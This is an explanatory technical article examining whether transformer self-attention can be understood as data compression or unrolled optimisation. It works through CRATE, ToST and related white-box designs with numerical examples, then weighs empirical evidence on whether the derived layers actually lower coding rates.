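# Self-attention as data compression or optimisation: the theories and whether they explain trained models

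## What does it mean to say that attention compresses or optimises?

A transformer is the kind of neural network inside most current large language models. It turns a text or an image into a set of vectors (lists of numbers) and changes those vectors layer by layer, until a final step converts them into an answer. Attention layers are the ones that let one part of the input affect another. Engineers found this design mostly by experiment, and *YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026) still describes it as largely empirical. Some theorists looking for a principle behind the design argue that an attention layer carries out a step of data compression. Others argue that it carries out a step of an optimisation procedure, which improves a solution little by little.

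If either group is right about the models people use, we could state what the layers are for, and perhaps use that to explain and predict what a model does. But "attention optimises" can mean several claims, some much easier to establish than others.

### Inside an attention layer

The model represents each input token, such as a word piece or an image patch, as a vector x. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, Q, K and V, to get a query q = Qx, a key k = Kx and a value v = Vx. The dot product of one token's query and another's key is a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the key to a label for the available information and the value to the information itself.

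A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into weights: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The layer's output for a token is the average of the values under those weights. In roughly the notation of Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, the weight that token i gives to token j, and the output for token i, are:

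aᵢⱼ = exp(β qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(β qᵢ·kₘ)

Attention(X)ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The constant β controls how sharply the weights favour the highest score. In models that generate text, the sums cover only token i and the tokens before it.

In a small example, the three tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), β is 1, and all three matrices are the identity, so the queries, keys and values equal the tokens. The first token's scores with the three tokens are 1, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 2.72, which give softmax weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The weighted average of the three vectors is (0.84, 0.58).

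The model adds this average to the token's old vector rather than replacing it, so the first token goes from (1, 0) to (1.84, 0.58). This addition is called the residual connection. It matters for what follows because a step in an optimisation algorithm also adds a correction to the old position.

A real layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own Q, K and V, and combines their outputs. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately and, like attention, adds its result to the existing vector. Normalisation steps keep the vectors from growing without limit.

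### Gradient steps and unrolled optimisation

An objective is a number we want to make small or large. Suppose the data are two examples of an unknown rule, which maps input 1 to output 2 and input 2 to output 4. The model is a straight line through zero, output = w × input, and the objective is half the average squared error. When w is 0, the objective is 5.

The gradient is the slope of the objective with respect to whatever is being adjusted, here w. At w = 0 the slope is −5, so the objective falls as w rises. A gradient step moves w against the slope by an amount proportional to it. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 0 to 0.5 and the objective falls from 5 to about 2.8. A second step takes w to 0.875, and further steps bring it closer to 2, the right answer.

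Unrolled optimisation turns such a procedure into a neural network. The designer picks an objective and an iterative algorithm, fixes the number of iterations, and makes each iteration one layer. Some parameters of the update become the layer's trainable weights, as *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes. In the example, the step size could be such a weight. Training on many problems with inputs 1 and 2 would set it to 0.4, because that step size takes w from zero to the right value in one update. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) surveys the method's long use in signal and image processing.

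"Optimisation" can refer to two processes here. The first is training, in which developers adjust a network's weights over many examples, and nobody disputes that this is optimisation. The second happens after training, when the weights stay fixed and one input passes through the layers, and this is the process the theories concern. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, call the first backward "learning" and the second forward "optimization".

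### Compression at a fixed precision

Storing a vector of real numbers exactly would take infinitely many digits, so any practical code is lossy, meaning that it accepts some error. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) explains how many bits such a code needs by covering the region where the vectors lie with small balls of equal radius and numbering the balls. Each vector is stored as the number of a ball that contains it, which takes log₂ n bits if there are n balls. The vector is then approximated by the ball's centre, with an error of at most the radius.

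A 16-by-16 square holds 256 square cells of side 1, so recording which cell a point is in takes 8 bits. If all the points lie along one horizontal line across the square, they occupy only 16 cells, and 4 bits per point give the same precision. A process that moved scattered points onto such a line would have compressed them in this sense. The coding rate estimates the number of bits needed per point for a given set of vectors.

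A layer that compresses its tokens outputs as many vectors, with as many entries, as it took in, so it saves no memory, but the vectors take fewer bits to describe. The bit count can also fall just because the vectors shrink. For example, shrinking the whole square to 8 by 8 lowers the count from 8 bits to 6 without improving the arrangement. A falling bit count is therefore informative only if we know how the scale of the vectors has changed.

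### Two things attention might optimise

On one reading, the optimisation is over the token vectors, and each layer moves them to lower some quantity. Let L(y) be the logarithm of Σⱼ exp(y·xⱼ), which is large when y points the same way as the tokens around it. The gradient of L is exactly the softmax-weighted average in the attention formula. So in the three-token example, the move from (1, 0) to (1.84, 0.58) was a gradient ascent step on L with step size 1, and it raised L from 1.86 to 2.96. The same move lowers the energy function −L, a single number computed from the token vectors.

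That result assumed identity matrices and two other tokens that stayed fixed. With learned matrices, the link to optimisation is looser. Zimin and colleagues treat attention as a gradient step on an energy of interaction between tokens, and the MLP as a step on a second energy that depends on each token alone, with the learned matrices modifying both steps. They note that a learned value matrix can push tokens apart as well as pull them together, so they do not claim that a transformer consistently lowers or raises one fixed energy. The compression theories also fit this reading, and the quantity they optimise is a number of bits, usually alongside other terms.

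The other reading concerns in-context learning, in which a language model often improves at a task when the prompt includes a few solved examples, although its weights do not change. On this reading, attention fits a small implicit model, such as a linear regression, to the examples while it processes the prompt.

The line-fitting problem shows how that could be possible. After one gradient step from zero, w was 0.5, so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 1.5. An attention layer without the softmax can take the example inputs as keys, the example outputs as values and the new input as the query. Each example then contributes key × query × value, which gives 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Multiplying the sum, 30, by the step size over the number of examples, 0.1/2, again gives 1.5. The layer makes the same prediction as a model that took a gradient step, even though w is not one of the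 layer's weights.

These readings are easily confused because both describe gradient steps inside the forward pass, but they concern different objects. An energy of the token vectors is defined for any input, including a prompt with no examples, whereas the error of an implicit model is defined only when the prompt supplies something to fit. A model could fit a regression to its prompt while its token vectors spread out and required more bits to encode, so evidence for one reading is little evidence for the other.

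### Weights that exist, layers by design, models as trained

Under either reading, claims about attention vary widely in strength. The weakest is an existence claim, which says that some setting of the weights would make a transformer carry out the procedure. The regression arithmetic above is a small example. *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yang, Huang and Wipf, 2022) proves another existence claim by giving an energy that a certain softmax attention update never increases. With trainable parameters, the construction requires a symmetric matrix where ordinary attention allows any matrix.

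A design claim goes further in one respect, because researchers start from an objective and derive a new architecture whose layers are meant to lower it. Yu and colleagues did this with CRATE, a transformer-like network for compressing tokens. Zimin and colleagues built YuriiFormer from an accelerated form of gradient descent, and it reached lower prediction error than a conventional baseline on two text datasets. This result is a good reason to take the optimisation view seriously as a source of designs, but it is only weak evidence that the view describes the baseline, since the added momentum might help for reasons unrelated to an energy.

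A further claim is that attention in an ordinary transformer compresses or optimises after ordinary training, which is probably what most readers take from the titles of such papers. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) criticise work on in-context learning for presenting existence results as if they supported this claim.

The inference fails even for a very simple task. PARITY asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, worked out by hand the weights of a two-layer transformer that solves it:

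- The first attention layer gives every position equal weight, so its average reveals the share of 1s in the string.
- The MLP uses that share to mark a single position, the one whose number equals the count of 1s.
- In the second attention layer one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the mark sits at an odd position and negative if it sits at an even one.

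They implemented this network, and it was right every time on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. They also found that transformers trained in the usual way from random weights do not learn the task, even though weights that solve it exist.

The construction encodes positions in an unusual way that depends on the length of the string, which might seem like cheating. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) mostly answers this objection with a four-layer version that uses standard softmax attention and position codes that do not depend on length. It also proves that one layer can never compute PARITY. The paper lists three reasons training can fail, and a construction rules out only the first: the right weights may not exist, the model may be so large that it overfits, or the landscape of the objective may be too rugged for gradient descent.

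The PARITY example does not rule out that training sometimes finds a hand-built solution. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that earlier constructions came with no guarantee that an algorithm could find them, and investigates whether training can find one that implements gradient descent. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, note that there is a large literature on what transformers can represent but little on whether they can learn it.

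### Evidence about ordinary trained models

The easiest test is to compare a model's outputs with those of a proposed procedure, but its value depends heavily on the choice of inputs. In the earlier line-fitting problem, with a step size of 0.4, one gradient step gives w = 2 and predicts 6 for an input of 3. Exact least squares, which solves for the best line directly, also predicts 6. A model that answers 6 could be using either method, or it may have seen many similar prompts. If the example inputs are doubled to 2 and 4, and their outputs to 4 and 8, the rule is still "multiply by two", and least squares still predicts 6. But the gradient step overshoots to w = 8 and predicts 24. Rival procedures tend to give different answers on prompts unlike those in training, so a match there is much stronger evidence than a match on familiar prompts.

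Matching outputs do not show how the model produced them. An iterative account also predicts that each layer should move the implicit model one step on, or lower the energy. Researchers can check this by computing the relevant quantity after each layer, or by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that tries to recover something like w from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it.

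Some patterns also appear without any training. An average never lies outside the range of the points it averages, so if a head's value matrix is the identity, its outputs cannot spread wider than its inputs, whatever its queries and keys. An obvious way to test a report that attention draws tokens together is to compare the trained network with one that has random weights. A similar result in the random network would mean that the effect comes from the architecture rather than from learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists missing baselines of this sort among the field's persistent weaknesses.

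Interventions give the most direct evidence. Researchers can disable a component and see whether the behaviour suffers (a test of necessity), or disable everything else and see whether it persists (a test of sufficiency). Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both results with the effect of disabling randomly chosen components of the same size. They also describe interchange interventions, which copy internal activity from one input into the processing of another. To test the regression account this way, researchers could run one prompt whose rule is "multiply by two" and another whose rule is "multiply by five", then copy the activity that supposedly holds w from the second run into the first. The answer for an input of 3 should change from 6 to 15. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because many behaviours run through several redundant pathways, and disabling one may change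 little even if it normally produces the behaviour.

### What explaining and predicting would require

To explain a model's answer with one of these theories, researchers would have to show more than a mathematical resemblance between attention and a gradient step. They would have to name the quantity that attention lowers, identify the heads and layers that lower it in that model, and show by intervention that the answer depends on them. They would also have to report how much of the behaviour remains unexplained, because an account may be correct but cover only a tenth of the prompts.

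Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how useful an explanation is by how much it improves people's accuracy when they forecast a model's behaviour on new inputs. If people forecast correctly 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the gain is 15 percentage points. Someone who knew that a model took a single gradient step of size 0.4 could forecast the mistaken answer of 24 before running the prompt, and would do much better than someone who had only seen it answer 6. Many energy accounts would be unlikely to give a comparable gain. If a quantity falls at every layer on every prompt, knowing that it falls doesn't help predict which answer the model will produce.

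## How can an attention layer be derived from data compression?

Yu and colleagues derived CRATE by writing a formula for the number of bits needed to encode a set of tokens, taking a gradient step that lowers this number, and simplifying the step until it resembled attention. Some of the simplifications are exact under specific conditions. Others replace one expression with another that has a similar role, and Yu and colleagues do not bound the resulting error. The difference matters because a layer built from a poor approximation may not lower the number of bits at all.

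### The coding rate

Let Z be a matrix whose N columns are the tokens, each a list of d numbers. The coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZZᵀ), with α = d/(Nε²)

Here Zᵀ is the transpose of Z, I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant, and ε is the allowed coding error. With natural logarithms, the formula estimates how many nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) are needed per token to store vectors drawn from a single Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution centred on zero.

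Rotating the axes so that the tokens' coordinates along different axes are uncorrelated simplifies the determinant. The coding rate is then the sum of ½ log(1 + αsᵢ) over all the axes, where sᵢ is the sum of the tokens' squared coordinates along axis i. An axis along which the tokens vary by much less than ε adds almost nothing, so tokens close to a line or a plane have a low coding rate even in a space with hundreds of dimensions. With α = 1, for example, two tokens of length 1 have a coding rate of 0.69 nats if they are at right angles and 0.55 nats if they lie along the same line.

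### Subspaces and sparsity

A single Gaussian is a poor description of most real tokens. Patches of sky, for instance, vary in different ways from patches of fur. CRATE therefore assumes that the tokens lie near several low-dimensional subspaces, such as lines or planes through zero. Subspace k has a basis Uₖ, a matrix with p perpendicular columns of length 1, and UₖᵀZ contains the tokens' coordinates within that subspace. The rate R^c adds up the coding rates of these coordinates over all K subspaces:

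R^c(Z) = Σₖ ½ log det(I + γ(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)), with γ = p/(Nε²)

Yu and colleagues use this sum as an upper bound on the tokens' true coding rate, which is impossible to compute without knowing how the tokens depend on one another.

The full objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

R(Z) − R^c(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

where ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in Z and λ is the penalty for each. R rewards tokens for spreading out over many directions. Subtracting R^c rewards them for being cheap to store once the code makes use of the subspaces. Shrinking every token to zero would bring R^c down to zero, but R would then be zero as well. The count of nonzero entries is there because rotating the tokens and the subspaces together changes neither rate. Among these equally good rotations, the penalty favours the ones that line the subspaces up with the coordinate axes, so that each token has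 few nonzero entries.

ReduNet, an earlier network by several of the same researchers, came from a version of this objective without the sparsity penalty. Its R^c required a label assigning each token to a group. CRATE replaces these labels with learned subspaces. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ReduNet's layers also needed computationally heavy matrix inverses and that it never performed competitively on large datasets.

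### From the gradient to a softmax

CRATE splits the objective between the two halves of a layer. The attention half lowers R^c, and a replacement for the MLP handles R and the sparsity penalty. Alternating between parts of an objective is a common technique, but here a step that lowers R^c may lower R by just as much, so it may not improve the overall objective.

For a single number a, the slope of ½ log(1 + γa²) is γa/(1 + γa²). The gradient of R^c has the same form, except that a matrix inverse takes the place of the division. If Aₖ stands for UₖᵀZ, the exact gradient is

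∇R^c(Z) = γ Σₖ UₖAₖ(I + γAₖᵀAₖ)⁻¹

The matrix AₖᵀAₖ has one row and one column per token. Its entry (i, j) is the dot product of tokens i and j within subspace k, which is much like an attention score.

Take one head, one dimension, a scale factor γ of 1, and two tokens, 1 and −1. The sum of their squares is 2, so the rate is ½ ln(1 + 2) = ½ ln 3, or about 0.55 nats. The inverse here has the effect of dividing each token by 3, which gives a gradient of ⅓ for the first token and −⅓ for the second. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts these and leaves ⅔ and −⅔. Both tokens have shrunk by a third, and the rate is now ½ ln(1 + 8/9), or about 0.32. (With one head covering the whole space, R and R^c are equal, so the step lowers both and their difference stays at zero.)

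With many tokens, inverting such a matrix for every head is costly. Yu and colleagues avoid it with three approximations:

1. They expand the inverse as a series, I − γAₖᵀAₖ + (γAₖᵀAₖ)² − …, and keep only the first two terms. This is accurate when γAₖᵀAₖ is small, and the series does not even converge when its largest eigenvalue is 1 or more. In the example that eigenvalue is 2, so the truncation replaces the correct factor of ⅓ with 1 − 2 = −1. With this approximation alone, a step of size 1 would double both tokens and raise the rate from 0.55 nats to about 1.10.
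2. They replace the remaining AₖᵀAₖ with softmax(AₖᵀAₖ), taking the softmax down each column. Their reason is that a token should draw only on tokens from its own subspace, and the softmax turns dot products into something like probabilities of membership. This is a heuristic and does not follow from the gradient.
3. They replace Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ, the sum of the tokens' projections onto all the subspaces, with Z itself. This is exact if the subspaces are perpendicular to one another and together fill the space. It is also nearly exact if each token lies close to one subspace and the subspaces are close to perpendicular.

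After these changes, a gradient step of size κ becomes

Z − κ∇R^c(Z) ≈ (1 − κγ)Z + κγ MSSA(Z)

MSSA(Z) = γ Σₖ UₖAₖ softmax(AₖᵀAₖ)

In multi-head subspace self-attention (MSSA), each head projects the tokens onto its subspace, compares the projections by dot products, averages them using softmax weights, and maps the averages back to the full space.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument for the softmax. The two tokens lie on the same line, so they share a subspace, but they point in opposite directions along it. The first token's scores are 1 with itself and −1 with the other token, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The softmax therefore measures similarity of direction rather than membership of the same subspace. The weighted average for the first token is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, so with κγ = 1 the formula moves the tokens to 0.76 and −0.76, fairly close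 to the exact ⅔ and −⅔.

### A second route through denoising

Yu and colleagues reach a similar operator without any mention of bits. Suppose that a token x consists of a clean vector z plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and that z comes from one of K Gaussians, each confined to its own subspace. The task is to estimate z with the smallest possible average squared error. Tweedie's formula, a standard result in statistics, gives the best estimate exactly:

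E[z | x] = x + σ²∇ log q(x)

where q is the probability density of the noisy tokens. For this mixture the gradient has an explicit form. It simplifies if the noise is small compared with the spread of the clean tokens, and if the K Gaussians meet a condition that cancels their separate scale factors:

E[z | x] ≈ Σₖ wₖUₖUₖᵀx

The vector UₖUₖᵀx is the projection of x onto subspace k. The weights wₖ come from a softmax over the K values ‖Uₖᵀx‖²/(2σ²), and each wₖ is roughly the probability that the clean token came from subspace k.

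Suppose the two subspaces are the axes of a plane, x is (1, 0.5) and σ is 0.5. The weights are 0.82 and 0.18, and the estimate is (0.82, 0.09). If σ is 0.25, the weights are 0.998 and 0.002, and the estimate is almost exactly (1, 0). As the noise gets smaller, denoising approaches projection onto the nearest subspace.

This softmax runs over subspaces, whereas the one in attention runs over tokens. If there is only one token, the attention softmax has a single score and returns a weight of 1. CRATE's operator then adds the projections onto all the subspaces with equal weight, and for (1, 0.5) the sum is (1, 0.5) again. The difference in how the two operators combine the heads seems more serious than Yu and colleagues suggest when they call it minor, because the unequal weights produce all of the denoising in this example.

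In the longer 2024 version of their paper, Yu and colleagues connect the two routes more firmly with a theorem. It assumes many tokens with vanishingly small noise, each equally likely to come from any subspace, and dimensions in proportions typical of practical transformers. Under these assumptions, the negative gradient of R^c at each token points towards the nearest subspace, so compressing and denoising move the token in the same direction. The theorem applies to the exact gradient, which includes a matrix inverse, so it does not justify the softmax version. They also use the connection to design a decoder, a network that turns compressed tokens back into data. Its layers subtract the attention output where the encoder's layers add it.

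### The sparsifying step

The second half of a CRATE layer is meant to raise R(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀. The gradient of R contains another matrix inverse, which Yu and colleagues avoid by holding R roughly constant. They introduce a learned d-by-d matrix D, called a dictionary, and assume that its columns are nearly perpendicular and of length 1. They then look for new tokens Y with few nonzero entries such that DY ≈ Z. Multiplying by such a matrix is close to a rotation, so Y and Z have nearly the same coding rate, and the layer only has to make the tokens sparser.

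It is hard to minimise a count of nonzero entries directly. The usual substitute is the sum of absolute values, written ‖Y‖₁, which turns the task into a well-known problem called the LASSO. Yu and colleagues also require every entry of Y to be zero or positive, so the problem is to minimise

λ‖Y‖₁ + ½‖Z − DY‖², with Y ≥ 0

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves problems like this by repeating a simple update. CRATE performs the update once, starting from Y = Z:

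ISTA(Z) = ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

The term with Dᵀ is a gradient step of size η on the squared error. Subtracting ηλ then lowers every entry by the same amount, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. Both η and λ default to 0.1, so the threshold ηλ is 0.01. If D is the identity matrix, the gradient term vanishes, and a token (0.8, 0.005, −0.3) becomes (0.79, 0, 0).

The update is an ISTA step for the LASSO problem, but Yu and colleagues describe the move from the original objective to that problem as heuristic. In an appendix, they derive a similar ReLU layer more rigorously by bounding how sharply R can curve. This derivation assumes that all the tokens have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, which they expect to be true when training begins.

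Like an MLP, the ISTA step transforms each token separately. An ordinary MLP has two different weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them, whereas CRATE uses the same matrix D twice and applies the ReLU last, to the sum of the old token and the correction. Every entry of a CRATE layer's output is therefore zero or positive.

### A complete layer and how it differs from a standard one

One CRATE layer consists of the two steps in sequence:

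Z_mid = Z + MSSA(Z)

Z_next = ISTA(Z_mid)

The first line of the layer as built leaves the old tokens unscaled, as a residual connection does in a standard transformer, whereas the derived step multiplied them by 1 − κγ. The layer also applies a normalisation step before each half.

Each layer has its own subspaces and dictionary, which the network learns through ordinary training, for example on labelled images. The training loss for image classification does not include a coding rate. The derivation shows what a layer would do if the matrices Uₖ described subspaces near the incoming tokens. Whether training produces such matrices is an empirical question.

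A CRATE head uses Uₖᵀ for its queries, keys and values, whereas a standard head uses a separate matrix for each. As a result, before the softmax, the score that token i gives to token j must equal the score that j gives to i. A token's score with itself is its squared length within the subspace, and if all tokens have the same length there, no other score can exceed it. A standard head has neither restriction, so it can learn, for example, to make pronouns attend strongly to names without making names attend strongly to pronouns. Yu and colleagues present the shared matrix as mathematical confirmation of Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that the three matrices should be equal, but this confirmation depends on accepting sparse rate reduction as the right objective.

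The derivation also fixes the output matrix, which combines the heads, as γ times the bases U₁ to U_K placed side by side. The working model replaces it with a freely learned matrix W because this speeds up training considerably. The change weakens the claim that CRATE is a white-box model, since an arbitrary W can send a head's output in any direction, including one that increases R^c. Restoring the derived matrix lowered accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet from 70.8% to 63.3%, so 7.5 points of that accuracy depend on a component that the theory does not supply.

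### Compression without comparing tokens

The exact gradient of R^c can be written without comparing tokens pairwise, although such comparison is often considered the essence of attention. Aₖ(I + γAₖᵀAₖ)⁻¹ equals (I + γAₖAₖᵀ)⁻¹Aₖ by a standard matrix identity. The second form uses AₖAₖᵀ, which has a row and a column for each direction in the subspace, and each entry is a sum over all the tokens. CRATE approximates the first form. *Token Statistics Transformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) derives a layer close to the second.

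This derivation starts from the older version of R^c, in which each token has a probability of belonging to each group, and replaces the log determinant with an upper bound that depends only on the diagonal entries of the matrix. Let m be the average squared coordinate of the group's tokens along a given direction. That direction adds ½ log(1 + cm) to the bound, where c is d/ε². Computing the bound's gradient requires only ordinary division, and a gradient step shrinks every token's coordinate along the direction by a fraction proportional to c/(1 + cm).

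If c is 1 and the step size makes that fraction exactly 1/(1 + m), a direction with m = 9 shrinks by 10% and a direction with m = 0.1 shrinks by 91%. The layer preserves the directions that the group uses heavily and suppresses the others. The example with tokens 1 and −1 has only one direction, so the bound is exact, and a step of size 1 shrinks both tokens by a third, as the exact gradient did. Buchanan and colleagues explain that in general the bound is tight when the main directions of each group line up with the columns of its Uₖ.

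Tokens influence one another only through the averages m, so the layer's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while that of standard attention grows with the square of that number. The Token Statistics Transformer (ToST) still has a softmax, but it compares a token with each subspace, as in the denoising formula, to estimate which group the token belongs to. Wu and colleagues compute the gradient as if these probabilities were fixed, even though they change with the tokens. In practice they also drop the requirement that the columns of Uₖ be perpendicular, and they take most of the rest of the network from existing designs.

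On sequences of about 8,000 tokens, the base model took 46% of the time and 24% of the memory of a comparable GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It predicted text less well, with a loss (prediction error) of 3.20 at 110 million parameters, against 2.84 for GPT-2 at 124 million. A ToST with 304 million parameters reached 2.88. Wu and colleagues had not tuned the training settings for their model, so the gap may overstate its disadvantage. On ImageNet, the small ToST scored 77.9%, compared with 79.8% for a standard vision transformer of similar size.

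CRATE and ToST are derived from nearly the same objective, but CRATE's layer compares every pair of tokens and ToST's compares none. The objective therefore does not explain why transformers use softmax attention. CRATE's softmax over tokens came from the second of the three approximations, a substitution that Yu and colleagues chose knowing what attention looks like.

### Attention-only networks from subspace denoising

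*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps CRATE's attention operator but drops the sparsifying step, so each layer is Z + ηMSSA(Z), with an optional normalisation. The paper starts from a model of the tokens instead of a coding rate. In this model, each token has a signal in its own subspace and weaker noise in all the others, and each layer is meant to increase the signal-to-noise ratio. As motivation, the paper cites studies of trained language models in which token vectors lie close to a collection of low-dimensional subspaces.

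They prove that every layer multiplies this ratio by 1 + ητ, where η is the step size and τ is a threshold. If η is 0.5 and τ is 0.6, each layer multiplies the ratio by 1.3, and ten layers raise it almost fourteenfold. The proof assumes weak noise and many tokens, divided equally among perpendicular subspaces of equal dimension. It also changes the attention weights after the softmax, setting any weight above τ to τ and all the others to zero.

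With that last assumption, each token attends only to itself. The theorem requires τ to be greater than one half, and softmax weights add up to one, so at most one token can pass the threshold. Under the other assumptions, it is the token itself, because its dot product with itself is much larger than with any other token. Each layer therefore amplifies the part of each token that lies in that token's subspace and leaves the noise unchanged, without taking in anything from other tokens. The result is correct about signal and noise, but it explains little about how attention moves information between tokens.

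Wang and colleagues used the ordinary softmax in their experiments. They trained some networks with the derived operator and others with standard attention, all without MLPs. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the derived operator scored 25% with 102 million parameters and 29% with 182 million. Standard attention scored 38% with 122 million, close to the 40% of GPT-2 with 124 million. They conclude that subspace denoising is the core mechanism behind transformers and that MLPs add only marginal gains. The LAMBADA scores support the claim about MLPs better than the claim about denoising, because the networks did much better with separate query, key and value matrices, which the denoising account does not require.

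*PRISM* (2026) derives another transformer from rate reduction, as an operator that separates signal from noise. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) addresses the mismatch between the objective behind the layers and the loss that trains them. LeJEPA, a method for training on unlabelled data, pushes representations to spread out equally in all directions, which is close to what the expansion term R rewards. The paper builds this requirement into the objective and unrolls a different algorithm, the alternating direction method of multipliers, into a network that again consists only of attention layers.

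## Does the layer derived from compression in fact compress?

Each CRATE layer should first lower R^c, the number of nats needed to encode the tokens given the subspaces, and then make the tokens sparser. Anyone with a trained model can compute both quantities after every layer, which is a more direct test than most theories of attention allow. Yu and colleagues ran this test and concluded that CRATE behaves as its derivation predicts. A later group found that the attention half, on its own, does the opposite of what it should. Both findings may well be correct, because the two groups measured different things.

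### Measurements on ImageNet

Yu and colleagues passed 1,000 ImageNet samples through a trained CRATE-Small. They computed R^c after the attention half of each layer, and the share of nonzero entries after the sparsifying half. Both measures usually fell with depth. The main exception was the last layer, where the tokens became denser, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the linear classifier that follows it. Other model sizes gave similar curves, and models with more layers tended to reduce both measures more effectively.

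They also compared versions of CRATE-Base that had trained for different lengths of time. The untrained network did not optimise either quantity effectively, and the trained ones did much better. This supports the theory, because the training loss contained no coding rate. The learned subspaces of different heads were also close to perpendicular, as the derivation assumes, especially in later layers.

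The curves are better evidence about the whole network than about attention. Between successive measurements of R^c, the tokens pass through both an attention step and a sparsifying step, and either could cause the fall. Each layer also has its own subspaces, so the measure changes along with the tokens. Finally, R^c falls if the tokens merely shrink, and the curves leave out R, the term that guards against this.

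### Accuracy and scaling

On ImageNet, CRATE-Base labelled 70.8% of images correctly with 22.8 million parameters. ViT-Small, a standard vision transformer with 22.1 million, reached 72.4%. The gap was wider at the smallest size, where CRATE scored 66.7% and the standard model 71.5%, each with about 6 million parameters. More than tripling the size of CRATE-Base, to 77.6 million parameters, added only half a percentage point.

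In the longer version of their paper, Yu and colleagues report larger gaps on other tasks. After training without labels, CRATE-Base classified 59.9% of ImageNet images correctly by comparing them with their nearest neighbours, against 72.0% for ViT-Small. On web text, a 60-million-parameter CRATE had a loss of 3.37, compared with 3.04 for a GPT-2 of similar size.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, traced the poor scaling to the sparsifying half, which has an eighth of the parameters of an ordinary MLP. They made three changes to it:

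- They gave the dictionary four times as many columns as a token has entries, and ran two sparsifying steps instead of one. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 points.
- They used a second, separately learned dictionary to turn the sparse code back into a token, for another 2.0 points.
- They added a residual connection around the block, for another 0.7.

Together these changes raised a Base model's accuracy from 68.5% to 76.5%. With smaller image patches, and so more tokens per image, the new Base model reached 83.2% and the Large model 85.1%. The best earlier CRATE had scored 79.5% after training on the same larger dataset, ImageNet-21K. The new design still did worse than GPT-2 on text. Its loss was 3.14 with 120 million parameters, while GPT-2's was 2.85 with 124 million, although Yang and colleagues had completed only 55% of the planned training.

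These results show that a network with CRATE's attention can be accurate, but they give little evidence about whether that attention compresses. Each change left the attention half as it was and made the other half more like a standard MLP.

### The missing shrinking term

The implemented layer computes Z + MSSA(Z), omitting the factor 1 − κγ that shrinks the old tokens in the derived update. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, argue that this omission makes attention raise R^c instead of lowering it.

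Their argument uses the eigenvalues of I + γAₖᵀAₖ, the matrix inside the log determinant for head k. Call one of them μ. It is never less than 1, and it grows as the tokens spread out along the corresponding direction. R^c is the sum of ½ log μ over all the eigenvalues and heads, so lowering R^c means lowering the eigenvalues overall. Near μ = 1, the Taylor expansion of the logarithm gives

log μ ≈ (μ − 1) − ½(μ − 1)²

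A gradient step on the first-order term, μ − 1, shrinks the tokens, while a step on the second-order term, −½(μ − 1)², produces the part of the update that becomes attention. If a layer drops the first-order term and descends only on the second, it lowers −½(μ − 1)² by increasing μ. This also increases log μ, so the coding rate goes up.

In the earlier example with one head and the tokens 1 and −1, μ is 3 and the rate is 0.55 nats. The softmax average for the first token is 0.76. With κγ = 1, the possible updates give:

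| Update | New tokens | Rate in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient step | 0.67 and −0.67 | 0.32 |
| Derived formula, with shrinking | 0.76 and −0.76 | 0.39 |
| Layer as built, tokens plus attention | 1.76 and −1.76 | 0.99 |
| Sign flipped, tokens minus attention | 0.24 and −0.24 | 0.05 |

So the objection applies to the layer that Yu and colleagues built but, in this example, not to the formula they derived. Subtracting the attention output lowers the rate, though it far overshoots the exact step.

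Hu and colleagues then tested the update on random data and found that it raised R^c at every layer. They drew 196 tokens of 384 dimensions from a Gaussian distribution and passed them through 12 attention layers, each with six random perpendicular subspaces and no sparsifying step. They computed R^c before and after each layer's update using the same subspaces, so, unlike in the ImageNet curves, the measure stayed the same between the two values.

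Hu and colleagues repeated the run with other update rules. The exact gradient lowered the rate across the layers. Descending on the second-order term alone raised it, with or without the softmax. Keeping both Taylor terms but not the softmax also raised it, as it did for the tokens 1 and −1, so omitting the shrinking term can't be the only problem. They did not test the derived formula, which has both the shrinking term and the softmax.

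### Larger tokens or better-arranged tokens?

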